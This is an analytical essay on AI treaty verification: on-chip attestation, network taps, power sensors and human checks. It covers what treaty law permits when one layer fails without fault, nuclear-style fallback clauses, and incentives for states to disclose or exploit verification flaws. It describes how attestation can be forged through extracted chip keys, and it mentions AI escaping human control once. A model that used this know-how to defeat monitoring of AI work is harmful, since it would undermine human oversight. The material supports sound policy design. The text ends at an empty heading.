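# What an AI Treaty Should Do When One of Its Verification Methods Is Found Broken

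## Layered verification and what it means for one layer to break

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would commit states to limits on how they build or use AI systems, such as a cap on the computing used to train one model or a requirement to run certain tests before release. Verification lets each state check whether the others comply. Most proposals combine technical methods, such as security features inside AI chips or meters on their power supply, with human ones, such as inspectors and informants. The technical methods depend on thousands of identical devices, so a single design flaw can disable all the devices on the same day and cast doubt on all the data they produced in earlier years. Even if no state has cheated, the parties must then decide immediately whether to keep observing limits they can no longer check.

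States have reason to want such checks. A state that slows its AI programme while a rival presses ahead loses ground and may gain little safety, since the rival's systems could still help terrorists obtain weapons or escape human control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, that lawmakers in the United States and the government in China both appeared to retreat from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Verification can establish that a training run stayed under a given number of operations, but not whether that limit keeps anyone safe.

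### The six layers

To be confident that a state complies, a verifier has to establish four things: the computing jobs the state declared are the ones its chips ran, those jobs obeyed the rules, its known data centres ran no other large jobs, and it has no hidden data centres. A cheating state will target whichever of the four is easiest to defeat, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six verification layers, by which they mean sets of similar methods that each cover all four requirements and so, if fully built, could check compliance alone.

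The on-chip layer uses features built into the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets a verifier run agreed tests on another state's models and data without seeing them. This layer gives the most direct view of what a chip computed, since every other layer relies on inference from outside the chip. It also has the worst security problem, because the same chips do the work and the checking, their makers put speed first, and the supplier may belong to the state under inspection. Researchers with small budgets have broken such features several times.

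Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that it can be compared with what the state declared. Taps beside each chip would capture the most data, but installing them means redesigning connections that carry around a terabyte a second. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less, and the traffic there would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so most of it can't be recorded. Encrypted samples are unreadable unless the operator shares the key, and nobody yet has a complete method for reconstructing a workload from the samples.

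Analog sensors measure power draw, heat or electromagnetic signals. Combined with trusted chips that re-run samples of the declared work, they can show whether that work accounts for all the computing done. The measurements are imprecise, so a modest amount of undeclared work could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the parties' own intelligence services. They take advantage of how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These methods need little new technology and could start soon. It is unclear how well they would work, because a violator can involve only a few loyal people, and automating AI research further reduces the number needed. Intelligence services don't need the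 other side's cooperation, but their findings are hard for a third party to check.

### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI development and no state uses these layers to monitor another. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the White House's name for AI). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could at least carry the first warning of a broken verification device. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the official wording from both governments, which commits them to exchange views but contains no limits and nothing to verify. In late November the two presidents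 went a little further and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

The equipment is no further along than the diplomacy. Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and that the on-chip and external devices would likely be circumvented until research made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. They added that physical access, especially data centre inspections, can often substitute for missing technology.

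*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public text of an AI treaty, written article by article with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation which holds that building AI far beyond human ability under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, a limit slightly below the computing used to train leading models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. An H100-equivalent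 is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 16 such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Their Article VII comes close to addressing a broken layer. If the coalition's technical body judges that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance about some hardware, the operators must switch that hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off. The rule has the merit of applying whether or not anyone is guilty. But read literally, it would shut down most of the data centres in both countries if a widely used chip had a flaw. The technical body could limit the disruption by changing its methods, or by restricting the bandwidth between chips so that they could still run finished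 models but not train large new ones. The article sets no order or deadlines for these steps, and it does not address the months before the flaw was discovered. Since the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, a state that benefited from the flaw could presumably also stop the body from finding that it exists.

### Attestation, keys, baselines and continuity

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is and what software it runs. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it, and the verifier holds a matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its system software. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key and returns them. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with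 that of the approved software. The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer. A chip running approved software can then sign certificates about its work, for example that a certain model came from certain code and data, or that a chip assigned to a chatbot has done no training this week.

All of this depends on the signing key. Anyone who copies a chip's private key can use another machine to produce statements that pass the verifier's check. Scher and Thiergart give the example of location. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but once someone has extracted its key, a different machine can answer in its place while the chip sits in a hidden facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. The chip's designer normally holds another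 key, which approves software updates. If that key were stolen, every chip that accepts it would be at risk.

A baseline declaration is a state's account of its chips, sites and past training runs. Inspectors check later changes against it. The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days to file a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and requires an update at least every 90 days. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips at one site and inspectors later count 9,400. Comparing the count with the declaration shows that 600 chips are unaccounted for, and the state must then produce records of their transfer or destruction.

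Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken monitoring record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements without repeating them. The idea comes from nuclear inspection, where an inspector measures the contents of a container once and seals it. As long as the seal is intact and the camera footage is complete, nobody has to open it again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. A gap in the record creates a lot of work even if nothing happened during it, as the agency learned in Iran, because inspectors can re-establish what they knew only by measuring again.

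### An example agreement

A simple hypothetical treaty makes the consequences of a failure easier to calculate. Its terms are these.

| Element | Example agreement |
|---|---|
| Parties | Two rival states |
| Declared sites | 200 data centres in each state, averaging 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Total capacity | 2 million H100-equivalents in each state |
| Limit | No training run above 10^24 operations |
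| Main verification layer | Attestation by the AI chips |
| Second layer | Power sensors at the data centres |
| Human checks | Some on-site inspections |
| The incident | Discovery of a flaw that for 14 months allowed forged attestations |

The limit of 10^24 operations is low compared with what the hardware can do. If the chips run at half their peak rate, an average site performs about 5 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches the limit in about 56 hours. This is the site's breakout time, the time a party needs to complete a prohibited activity once it starts. Over 14 months the same site could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, enough for a run 180 times the legal size, so a party with just one dishonest data centre out of 200 could have committed a very serious violation.

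### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a power sensor burns out at one data centre and technicians need six days to replace it. That is longer than the breakout time, so the gap could matter in principle, but the chips at that site keep attesting and the sensors at the other 199 sites keep working. A treaty can leave single-device failures like this to a maintenance schedule.

Tampering by a party is different because someone is responsible. If an inspector finds a cut seal and a rewired sensor, the parties may argue over whether a company acted alone or on government orders, but treaties have procedures for accusations. Under the MIRI draft, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, and proven violations can lead to sanctions or the loss of hardware.

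A systemic flaw is a defect shared by every device or key of one kind, so the whole layer fails at once. Good practice makes this more likely when it leads parties to share designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties adopt the same open, jointly vetted designs for external monitoring devices, so that none has to fear hidden spying functions, but all parties then share any defect the vetting missed. Staff interviews and whistleblowers protect less against such flaws than against tampering, because an honest design error involves no conspirators who might reveal it. Repair may also be slow, because manufacturers can correct some faults with new software, but usually not those in the silicon itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion, and the two states in the example have a combined capacity of 4 million H100-equivalents. Such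 a loss is a no-fault failure unless someone shows that a party's breach caused it.

The most serious case is retroactive invalidation, the discovery that evidence already collected and relied on could have been false. A systemic flaw has this effect if it allows forgery, because the parties cannot tell false past attestations from true ones by inspecting the signatures. If the flaw only causes chips to stop reporting, the gaps are visible and the earlier record stands. In the example agreement, the record of 400 data centres over 14 months loses its value as proof. Any baseline updates that inspectors accepted because of attestations during that time also become doubtful.

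The power readings still work, so the two states have a chance of what engineers call graceful degradation, which means continuing at a lower but known level of assurance instead of collapsing. Assurance would be much lower, though. Power use may help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but Baker and colleagues consider such broad measurements too coarse to complete any of the four checks.

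Each state now has two bad options. If it carries on as before, it trusts a rival that can break the limit at a single site in less than three days with a much smaller risk of detection, and it knows that the rival is making the same calculation about it. If it declares the treaty dead, both sides are free to train whatever they like, and they may be abandoning a limit they had been obeying. The flaw made cheating possible, but it does not show that either state ever trained a forbidden model. It has also discredited much of the evidence that an honest state could have used to prove its compliance.

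## What treaty law says when verification fails and nobody is at fault

Unless their treaty provides otherwise, both states in the example agreement remain bound by the limit of 10^24 operations after attestation fails. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the general rules for agreements between states, requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith while it is in force. They may end or suspend it only on grounds found in the treaty or the Convention. Losing the means to check a rival is not among the Convention's grounds, though several come close. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, a state could use that instead, but it would give up the limit altogether, whereas some of the Convention's grounds also allow a temporary suspension.

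The best-known court case on these grounds concerned a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and run. Hungary feared for its drinking water and wetlands, suspended work in 1989 and then abandoned much of its share. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, and in October Czechoslovakia dammed the river. The International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), decided by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. Both countries had ratified the Convention only after 1977, so the judges relied on its main grounds as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. That matters for any AI treaty led by the United States,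 which has never ratified the Convention.

### Breach and impossibility

Under Article 60 of the Convention, one party to a two-state treaty may end it, or suspend all or part of it, if the other commits a material breach. A material breach means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. By definition, a no-fault verification failure is not a material breach.

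Suspecting a breach does not entitle a state to terminate a treaty. Hungary argued that the Czechoslovak substitute was a material breach, but the judges held that building it was lawful. The breach began only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river, five months after Hungary's notice of termination, so Hungary had acted too early even though the works were in plain view. A state in the example agreement would have a weaker case, since it would know only that its rival could have forged attestations.

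The wording of the verification duties could change the result. If the treaty obliges each state to install approved chips, both have complied. If it obliges each state to ensure that its chips report truthfully, a shared flaw could put both in breach at once. Under international law, a state breaches an obligation when its conduct doesn't match what the obligation requires, and bad intent is not generally required. Even a breach by both states might not release them from the treaty. Hungary also argued that both sides had broken the Danube treaty and that it had therefore ended. The International Court of Justice agreed that both had broken it, but held that this neither ended the treaty nor justified ending it.

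Article 61, on impossibility, allows a party to end a treaty if an object indispensable for carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, and to suspend the treaty if the impossibility is temporary. A party can't use this ground if its own breach caused the impossibility. The article doesn't excuse a party from the limit on training, since a state can always refrain from a training run. It fits the duty to provide valid attestations better, because for a time no chip can produce them. But the impossibility is temporary if the parties can repair or replace the chips, and great expense does not make replacement impossible. States at the conference that adopted the Convention considered extending the ground to payments that serious financial difficulties made impossible, but preferred the narrower rule.

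A government could still try to use the broken attestation duty to suspend the whole treaty. Under Article 44, a ground for suspension that relates only to certain clauses affects only those clauses, provided that they are separable from the rest, accepting them was not an essential basis of the other party's consent, and continuing with the remainder would not be unjust. A state could argue that nobody would have accepted the limit without attestation, so suspending one must suspend the other. Other parties could reply that attestation was never indispensable, since the treaty also provides for power sensors and inspections. A second verification method therefore has some legal value even when its measurements are coarse.

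### Changed circumstances

A state would probably put most of its effort into Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Circumstances have changed since the parties concluded the treaty. This is doubtful if the flaw was already in the chips at signature, because then only the parties' knowledge has changed.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent. A state could probably show this, since reliable checks are the reason rivals accept such limits at all.
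- The parties did not foresee the change. This is hard to argue when researchers have publicly broken similar chip features several times.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. The limit on training has become riskier to keep, but it is no stricter.

The court in the Danube case read Article 62 narrowly. Hungary pointed to political upheaval in both countries, the project's falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge, but the court found these insufficient even together. It added that a plea under Article 62 should succeed only in exceptional cases.

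The judges' findings on environmental knowledge are the most relevant to a broken verification layer. The 1977 treaty's articles on water quality and nature protection left the parties to agree on specific measures over time. The judges held that new scientific findings were not completely unforeseen, and that these articles, which they called "designed to accommodate change", allowed the parties to take account of them. A clause in an AI treaty that provides for the failure of a layer would probably have the same effect. It would prove in writing that the parties foresaw the failure, and it would give them a way to deal with it without leaving the treaty. It would also weaken a plea of impossibility, since the judges rejected Hungary's partly because the 1977 treaty already gave the parties the means to readjust it.

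Such a clause covers only what it describes. If it provides for the loss of attestation and the power sensors turn out to be broken as well, a state could argue that nobody foresaw a failure on that scale. Drafters can reduce this risk by describing the failure in general terms and adding a last resort for when no technical layer works.

If the flaw existed at signature, a state might instead claim error under Article 48. This applies when a state wrongly assumed a fact that was an essential basis of its consent when it concluded the treaty. The claim is more drastic because, if it succeeds, it invalidates the consent itself. But a state can't claim error if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible mistake, and the published warnings about chip security would make it difficult to argue that it had no notice.

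Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty continues may lose the right to invoke error, breach or changed circumstances. A government that kept to the AI treaty's limit without protest during a six-month investigation could weaken its legal position, so its lawyers would advise it to protest early. The AI treaty can remove that pressure by stating that compliance during an investigation waives no rights.

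### Suspension by agreement and the notice period

The parties can avoid all these tests by agreeing to a suspension. Article 57 allows suspension under the treaty's own terms, or at any time by consent of all the parties. During a suspension, the parties need not perform the suspended obligations toward each other, but Article 72 requires them to refrain from acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. If the example states suspended only the attestation duty, the limit would still bind them.

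Countries have paused treaty verification before when nobody was at fault. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections under New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note on American legal practice, the pause began in March 2020, and the United States declined to renew it in June 2022. The United States announced an inspection that August, and Russia exempted all its facilities the next day. The two governments found it easier to stop inspections together than to restart them, which is a reason to set the end of a suspension at the same time as its beginning.

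Without the other party's agreement, a state that invokes one of the Convention's grounds must follow Article 65. It notifies the other party in writing of the measure it proposes and the reasons, then waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful solution. If they haven't found one after 12 months, either may start a conciliation procedure.

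These periods are very long by the standards of AI training. In three months, an average site in the example agreement could perform nearly 40 times the permitted number of operations. A state could reasonably call this specially urgent, but urgency only shortens the waiting period, and the other side may still object. The Danube judgment offers little guidance on how short a notice may be. The judges called Hungary's notice premature because Czechoslovakia had not injured Hungary either when the notice was given or six days later, and they said that suitable periods vary from case to case. They ruled in 1997, eight years after Hungary stopped work.

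### Excuses and countermeasures

A state that cannot lawfully suspend the treaty might stop performing part of it and claim an excuse. The argument then moves from treaty law, which determines whether an agreement is in force, to the law of state responsibility, which determines whether a state must answer for not performing it. The rules are in *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of a text by the UN's International Law Commission.

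Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. An honest state whose chips can no longer produce valid attestations might be excused, but only from its duty to provide them. A state cannot use this defence if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it assumed the risk. A clause assigning the risk of hardware failure to the operators' governments could therefore remove the defence, so drafters should decide whether they want that result.

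A frightened government would plead necessity. It would argue that it must exceed the limit to protect itself because its rival may be secretly training a dangerous or decisive system. Article 25 of the 2001 text allows this plea only if exceeding the limit is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea.

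Hungary failed on several of these points. The International Court of Justice accepted that protecting Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers uncertain and not imminent. It held that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Hungary also had other options, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or purifying river water for Budapest, and their higher cost did not rule them out. Hungary had also helped to cause the situation. A state in the example agreement would face similar objections, since it would have no proof of a forbidden run and could still demand inspections and study the power readings.

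The state's best reply would be that waiting for proof makes no sense when a rival can complete a forbidden run within days. The judges accepted that a distant danger could qualify, but only if it is already certain to arrive. Even a successful plea would not end the treaty. The duty to comply would revive as soon as the necessity passed, and the state might owe compensation in the meantime.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally break an obligation but are lawful because they respond to another state's earlier breach. Before taking them, the injured state must call on the other to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate, and as far as possible they must allow both sides to resume performing their obligations. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate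 because it took 80 to 90 per cent of the water of a shared river, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first.

These conditions determine whether a state may withhold its own verification data. The United States did so in March 2023, when it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly figures on nuclear forces, and in June it stopped its day-to-day notifications. Russia had already suspended its participation in New START and was not providing its own data. Washington considered the suspension invalid, so it treated the missing data as a breach. American officials described their response as proportionate, reversible and intended to bring Russia back into compliance.

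In a no-fault failure, neither state has committed a breach that the other could respond to. If one of the example states stopped sharing its power readings because it no longer trusted the other's attestations, it would commit the first violation. If the rival then refused an inspection that the treaty required, withholding comparable data could be lawful, though it would remove evidence when little is left. A state can hand over withheld data later, but exceeding the training limit would be much harder to defend because the state could not undo what it gained from the forbidden run.

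### Fallback clauses

The general rules thus keep the limit in force but give neither state a new way to check it. The parties may write their own rules for this situation. Article 57 of the Convention allows a treaty to be suspended under its own terms, and under the 2001 articles on responsibility, special rules take precedence. An AI treaty would need a fallback clause, which would bring in a substitute verification method when the main one stops working.

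Nuclear trade agreements have contained such clauses for decades. When the United States exports reactors or fuel, the IAEA normally inspects them in the receiving country under arrangements known as safeguards. American law requires the partner to guarantee that safeguards will continue for as long as it controls the exported items, even if the parties end or suspend the agreement "for any reason" (statute text published by GovInfo).

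The agreement with India, which took effect in 2008, follows this model. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for Congress (Kerr, 2009), quotes the agreement's promise that safeguards will be maintained on all transferred nuclear material and equipment. It also quotes the State Department's explanation that if IAEA safeguards "fail to be applied", the two countries must arrange alternative measures. This duty depends only on whether safeguards are being applied, so nobody has to prove a breach or even agree on the cause.

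The American agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the Trump administration sent to Congress in August 2026, takes a different approach. Saudi Arabia declined to accept the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger IAEA inspection powers, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group critical of the deal. The two governments instead negotiated their own safeguards arrangement, which the IAEA would carry out. Its terms are much more specific, although it is a substitute chosen in advance rather than a fallback in case something fails.

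| | US–India | US–Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | IAEA safeguards fail to be applied | None; must be in place before nuclear cooperation starts |
| Substitute measures | Left for the two states to arrange | Site lists, descriptions of buildings, yearly updates and short-notice inspections |
| Notice of inspection | Left for the two states to arrange | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already at the site |
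| Coverage | Transferred material and equipment, and nuclear material made with them | Only sites where US–Saudi cooperation takes place |

The Indian wording would cover a no-fault failure, but it leaves the difficult negotiation until after the failure. If India and the United States could not agree on alternative measures, the United States might have a legal complaint but no inspectors on site. There is no well-known case of two states using such a clause, so how quickly it would work is a guess. Vague wording has already caused trouble in India's separate agreement with the IAEA, which mentions "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop. India did not define them, and the head of its atomic energy commission called them unspecified sovereign actions. The State Department had to insist that they could not weaken safeguards.

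The Saudi text avoids that uncertainty about content, but it would give inspectors extra access only at the sites it covers. The Arms Control Association therefore considers it insufficient to show that Saudi Arabia has no undeclared nuclear activities. An AI treaty with this limit would have the same weakness, because a state hiding a data centre would be unlikely to include it among the covered sites.

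American practice also separates failure from misconduct. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* that the United States must have the right to demand its exports back if a partner explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. Those are things a government chooses to do, while the duty to maintain safeguards applies whether or not the partner has done any of them.

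An AI treaty could combine the Indian trigger with the Saudi level of detail. The clause would apply whenever attestation stopped being reliable, for any reason. An annex would already list the substitute measures, because two rival governments are unlikely to negotiate them within a 56-hour breakout time. MIRI's draft has a similar trigger, but it requires the affected hardware to be switched off. The substitute measures must also be independent of whatever failed. The Saudi arrangement would be little help if the IAEA could no longer inspect, and power sensors would be no help in the example agreement if they signed their readings with the AI chips' compromised keys.

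## Getting flaws disclosed instead of hidden or exploited

A fallback clause has no effect until both parties know that the main verification method has failed. Sometimes one state's intelligence service or chip engineers will privately discover the flaw first. That state can disclose the flaw so that the parties can repair it, or keep it secret and watch for signs that its rival is using it. It can also exploit the flaw itself, which in the example agreement would mean training a model above the limit while its chips attest to something harmless.

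### When disclosure pays

A simple model of this choice needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the rival also finds the flaw.
- *L* is the state's loss if the rival does.
- *V* is the value of using the flaw in secret.
- *S* is the cost of the suspicion that disclosure brings, since the rival will ask how long the state has known and what it did in the meantime.

If the state keeps quiet, it gains *V* but faces an expected loss of *pL*. If it discloses, it avoids that loss but gives up *V* and incurs *S*. Disclosure is therefore the better choice when *pL* > *V* + *S*.

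Suppose *p* is 0.4, *L* is 100, *V* is 20 and *S* is 30, in arbitrary units. The state expects to lose 40 (*pL*) if it stays silent and 50 (*V* + *S*) if it discloses the flaw, so it hides the flaw. Under a no-fault rule, neither a flaw nor a prompt report of it would count as evidence of a breach. If the rule cuts *S* to 5, the state expects to lose only 25 by disclosing, so it reports the flaw. The rule doesn't have to reduce *S* to zero, since any *S* below 20 is enough.

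Watching in secret may be the hardest practice to end, though it can look like the responsible middle course. A state that only watches gets less from the flaw, say a *V* of 5. It also expects to notice cheating early, which might halve *L* to 50. Silence then has an expected loss of 20, while disclosure has an expected loss of 35 without the no-fault rule and 10 with it. So the cautious state also stays silent unless the treaty includes that rule.

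The model leaves out several things, including the danger that remains after disclosure, when the rival learns of a flaw it can exploit until engineers repair it. If the state expects to lose a further amount *R* during the repair, disclosure is worthwhile only when *pL* > *V* + *S* + *R*. In the first example with the no-fault rule, *R* would have to stay below 15, which is difficult with a breakout time of 56 hours unless other checks take over immediately.

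The model also treats *V* and *L* as separate, although what one state gains by cheating is roughly what the other fears. The state in the first example fears its rival's cheating five times as much as it values its own. A state that cared mainly about winning might put *V* at 100 too, and then it would not disclose the flaw however much suspicion fell. A government is also not a single decision-maker. The intelligence agency that found the flaw would get most of *V*, while the whole country would bear *L*, so the agency may recommend secrecy when disclosure would serve the state better.

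### How the United States and China handle flaws now

The US government decides case by case whether to reveal the flaws it finds. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers "zero-days", which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps in the original 2010 charter. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which include the CIA, the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. They have five days to respond, and if they can't agree, a board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. The board reconsiders each secret flaw annually, or within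 one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it.

The current charter, the White House's 2017 *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It also allows intermediate steps, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. Outsiders can't easily tell how the board applies this. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years, but gives no figure for the flaws it kept.

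American officials have defended keeping some flaws secret. In a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduces in *Document*, the White House cybersecurity coordinator called disclosing everything "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" and doubted that American disclosures would close the holes that adversaries use. The coordinator was in effect claiming that *V* is high and *p* is low in the model.

A treaty duty would have to override this process, because the board could otherwise weigh a verification flaw like any other and vote to keep it secret. It would also have to close the exemptions that, as Zetter explains, let agencies bypass the review for flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Delay is also a problem, because the steps can take about two weeks even when nobody objects to disclosure. In that time, an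 average site in the example agreement could reach the training limit six times.

China's rule gets information to the government much faster, requiring a report to the state within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). Three Chinese authorities issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Finders may not pass the details to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer (Vumetric, 2021, *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*). The state can also use these reports for espionage. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, found in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

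Under this rule, an engineer in Shanghai who found a flaw in an American attestation chip could tell the chip's maker but apparently not an international treaty body. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would bar China from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to report. But the engineer could still face punishment at home, so the treaty should require each party to make it legal to report flaws to the treaty body. The Chinese rule also requires companies to keep logs of incoming flaw reports for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. This requirement is worth copying because the logs could help establish who knew what and when, though six months is too short for a flaw that lasted 14 months.

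### Why suspicion lasts

Suspicion is likely to be greatest when the state that reports a flaw also supplied the design. The best-known reason for such distrust is Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) cites news reports from September 2013 that the NSA had put a back door in Dual EC DRBG. The reports also described a $250 million-a-year programme to make systems easier to spy on, partly by influencing standards. People then began to ask whether NIST's other standards contained hidden weaknesses.

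Much of that attention went to the elliptic curves NIST published in 2000, which are sets of public numbers that many digital signatures depend on. The designers derived the curves from starting numbers called seeds, using a method meant to stop anyone from choosing a curve directly. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and critics wondered whether it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve it could break. An NSA employee reportedly made the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgot the wording.

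The seeds turned out to have a mundane origin. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the AI company's model had traced them to timestamps. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result, showing that an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998 produces the published seeds. One suspected method of planting a weakness required choosing among about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 2^30, about a trillion times fewer, which rules that method out. One remaining oddity is that the same procedure also yields about as many valid seeds that nobody published.

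Specialists had mostly trusted the curves for years, but Valsorda says speculation, especially among non-specialists, damaged confidence in sound cryptography. The politicians who decide whether to stay in an AI treaty would mostly be non-specialists too. Accusations can also come from people who stand to gain from them. Koblitz and Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015) that in the 1990s, supporters of a competing system accused the NSA of putting a back door in an earlier signature standard.

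A no-fault rule can remove the legal consequences of reporting a flaw, but a rival may still doubt that the mistake was honest. Cutting *S* from 30 to 5 may therefore also require good records. If the NSA had kept the program that generated the seeds, it could have answered questions about them in an afternoon. Parties to an AI treaty could generate seeds together, each contributing some of the randomness, and keep a signed record of every design choice, so that a state reporting a flaw would be reporting a mistake in shared work.

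### How AI changes the chance of rediscovery

Governments have been able to keep some flaws secret for years. Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study of flaws that a private seller had made available to the US government, which generally lasted seven years or more before someone told the maker or a new version happened to remove them. AI systems are now speeding up the search for flaws. Monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, ProPublica reported in a story republished by Techdirt. The same model found new weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms that experts had studied for years. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000 each.

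In the model, *p* is the chance that the rival finds the flaw during the time the state plans to keep it secret. As a rough illustration, with *L* at 100 and *V* at 20, disclosure becomes the better choice once *p* passes 0.5 if *S* is 30, but once it passes 0.25 if *S* is 5. The table shows how long a state could plan to keep the secret before disclosure becomes the better choice, assuming that a rival's chance of finding a given flaw is constant over time.

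| Time in which a rival finds half of such flaws | Without a no-fault rule (*S* = 30) | With a no-fault rule (*S* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |

The seven-year figure is only a loose guide, since the RAND study could not count rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet. Faster discovery should also reduce *V*, because a secret that may not last is worth less. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this prospect for government hackers. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the United States must change its process for keeping flaws secret because AI is expected to discover so many.

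*p* may not rise as fast as the number of discoveries. If a chip has hundreds of undiscovered flaws, two states could each find dozens and have few in common, so disclosing one would do little to stop the rival. Overlap is more likely if both states search with similar AI systems. A state with much better AI might expect its rival to miss the flaws it found, and would then have more reason to stay silent. Most of the evidence is also about software, but outsiders often lack the detailed designs they would need to search a chip the same way.

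### Drafting the duty to disclose

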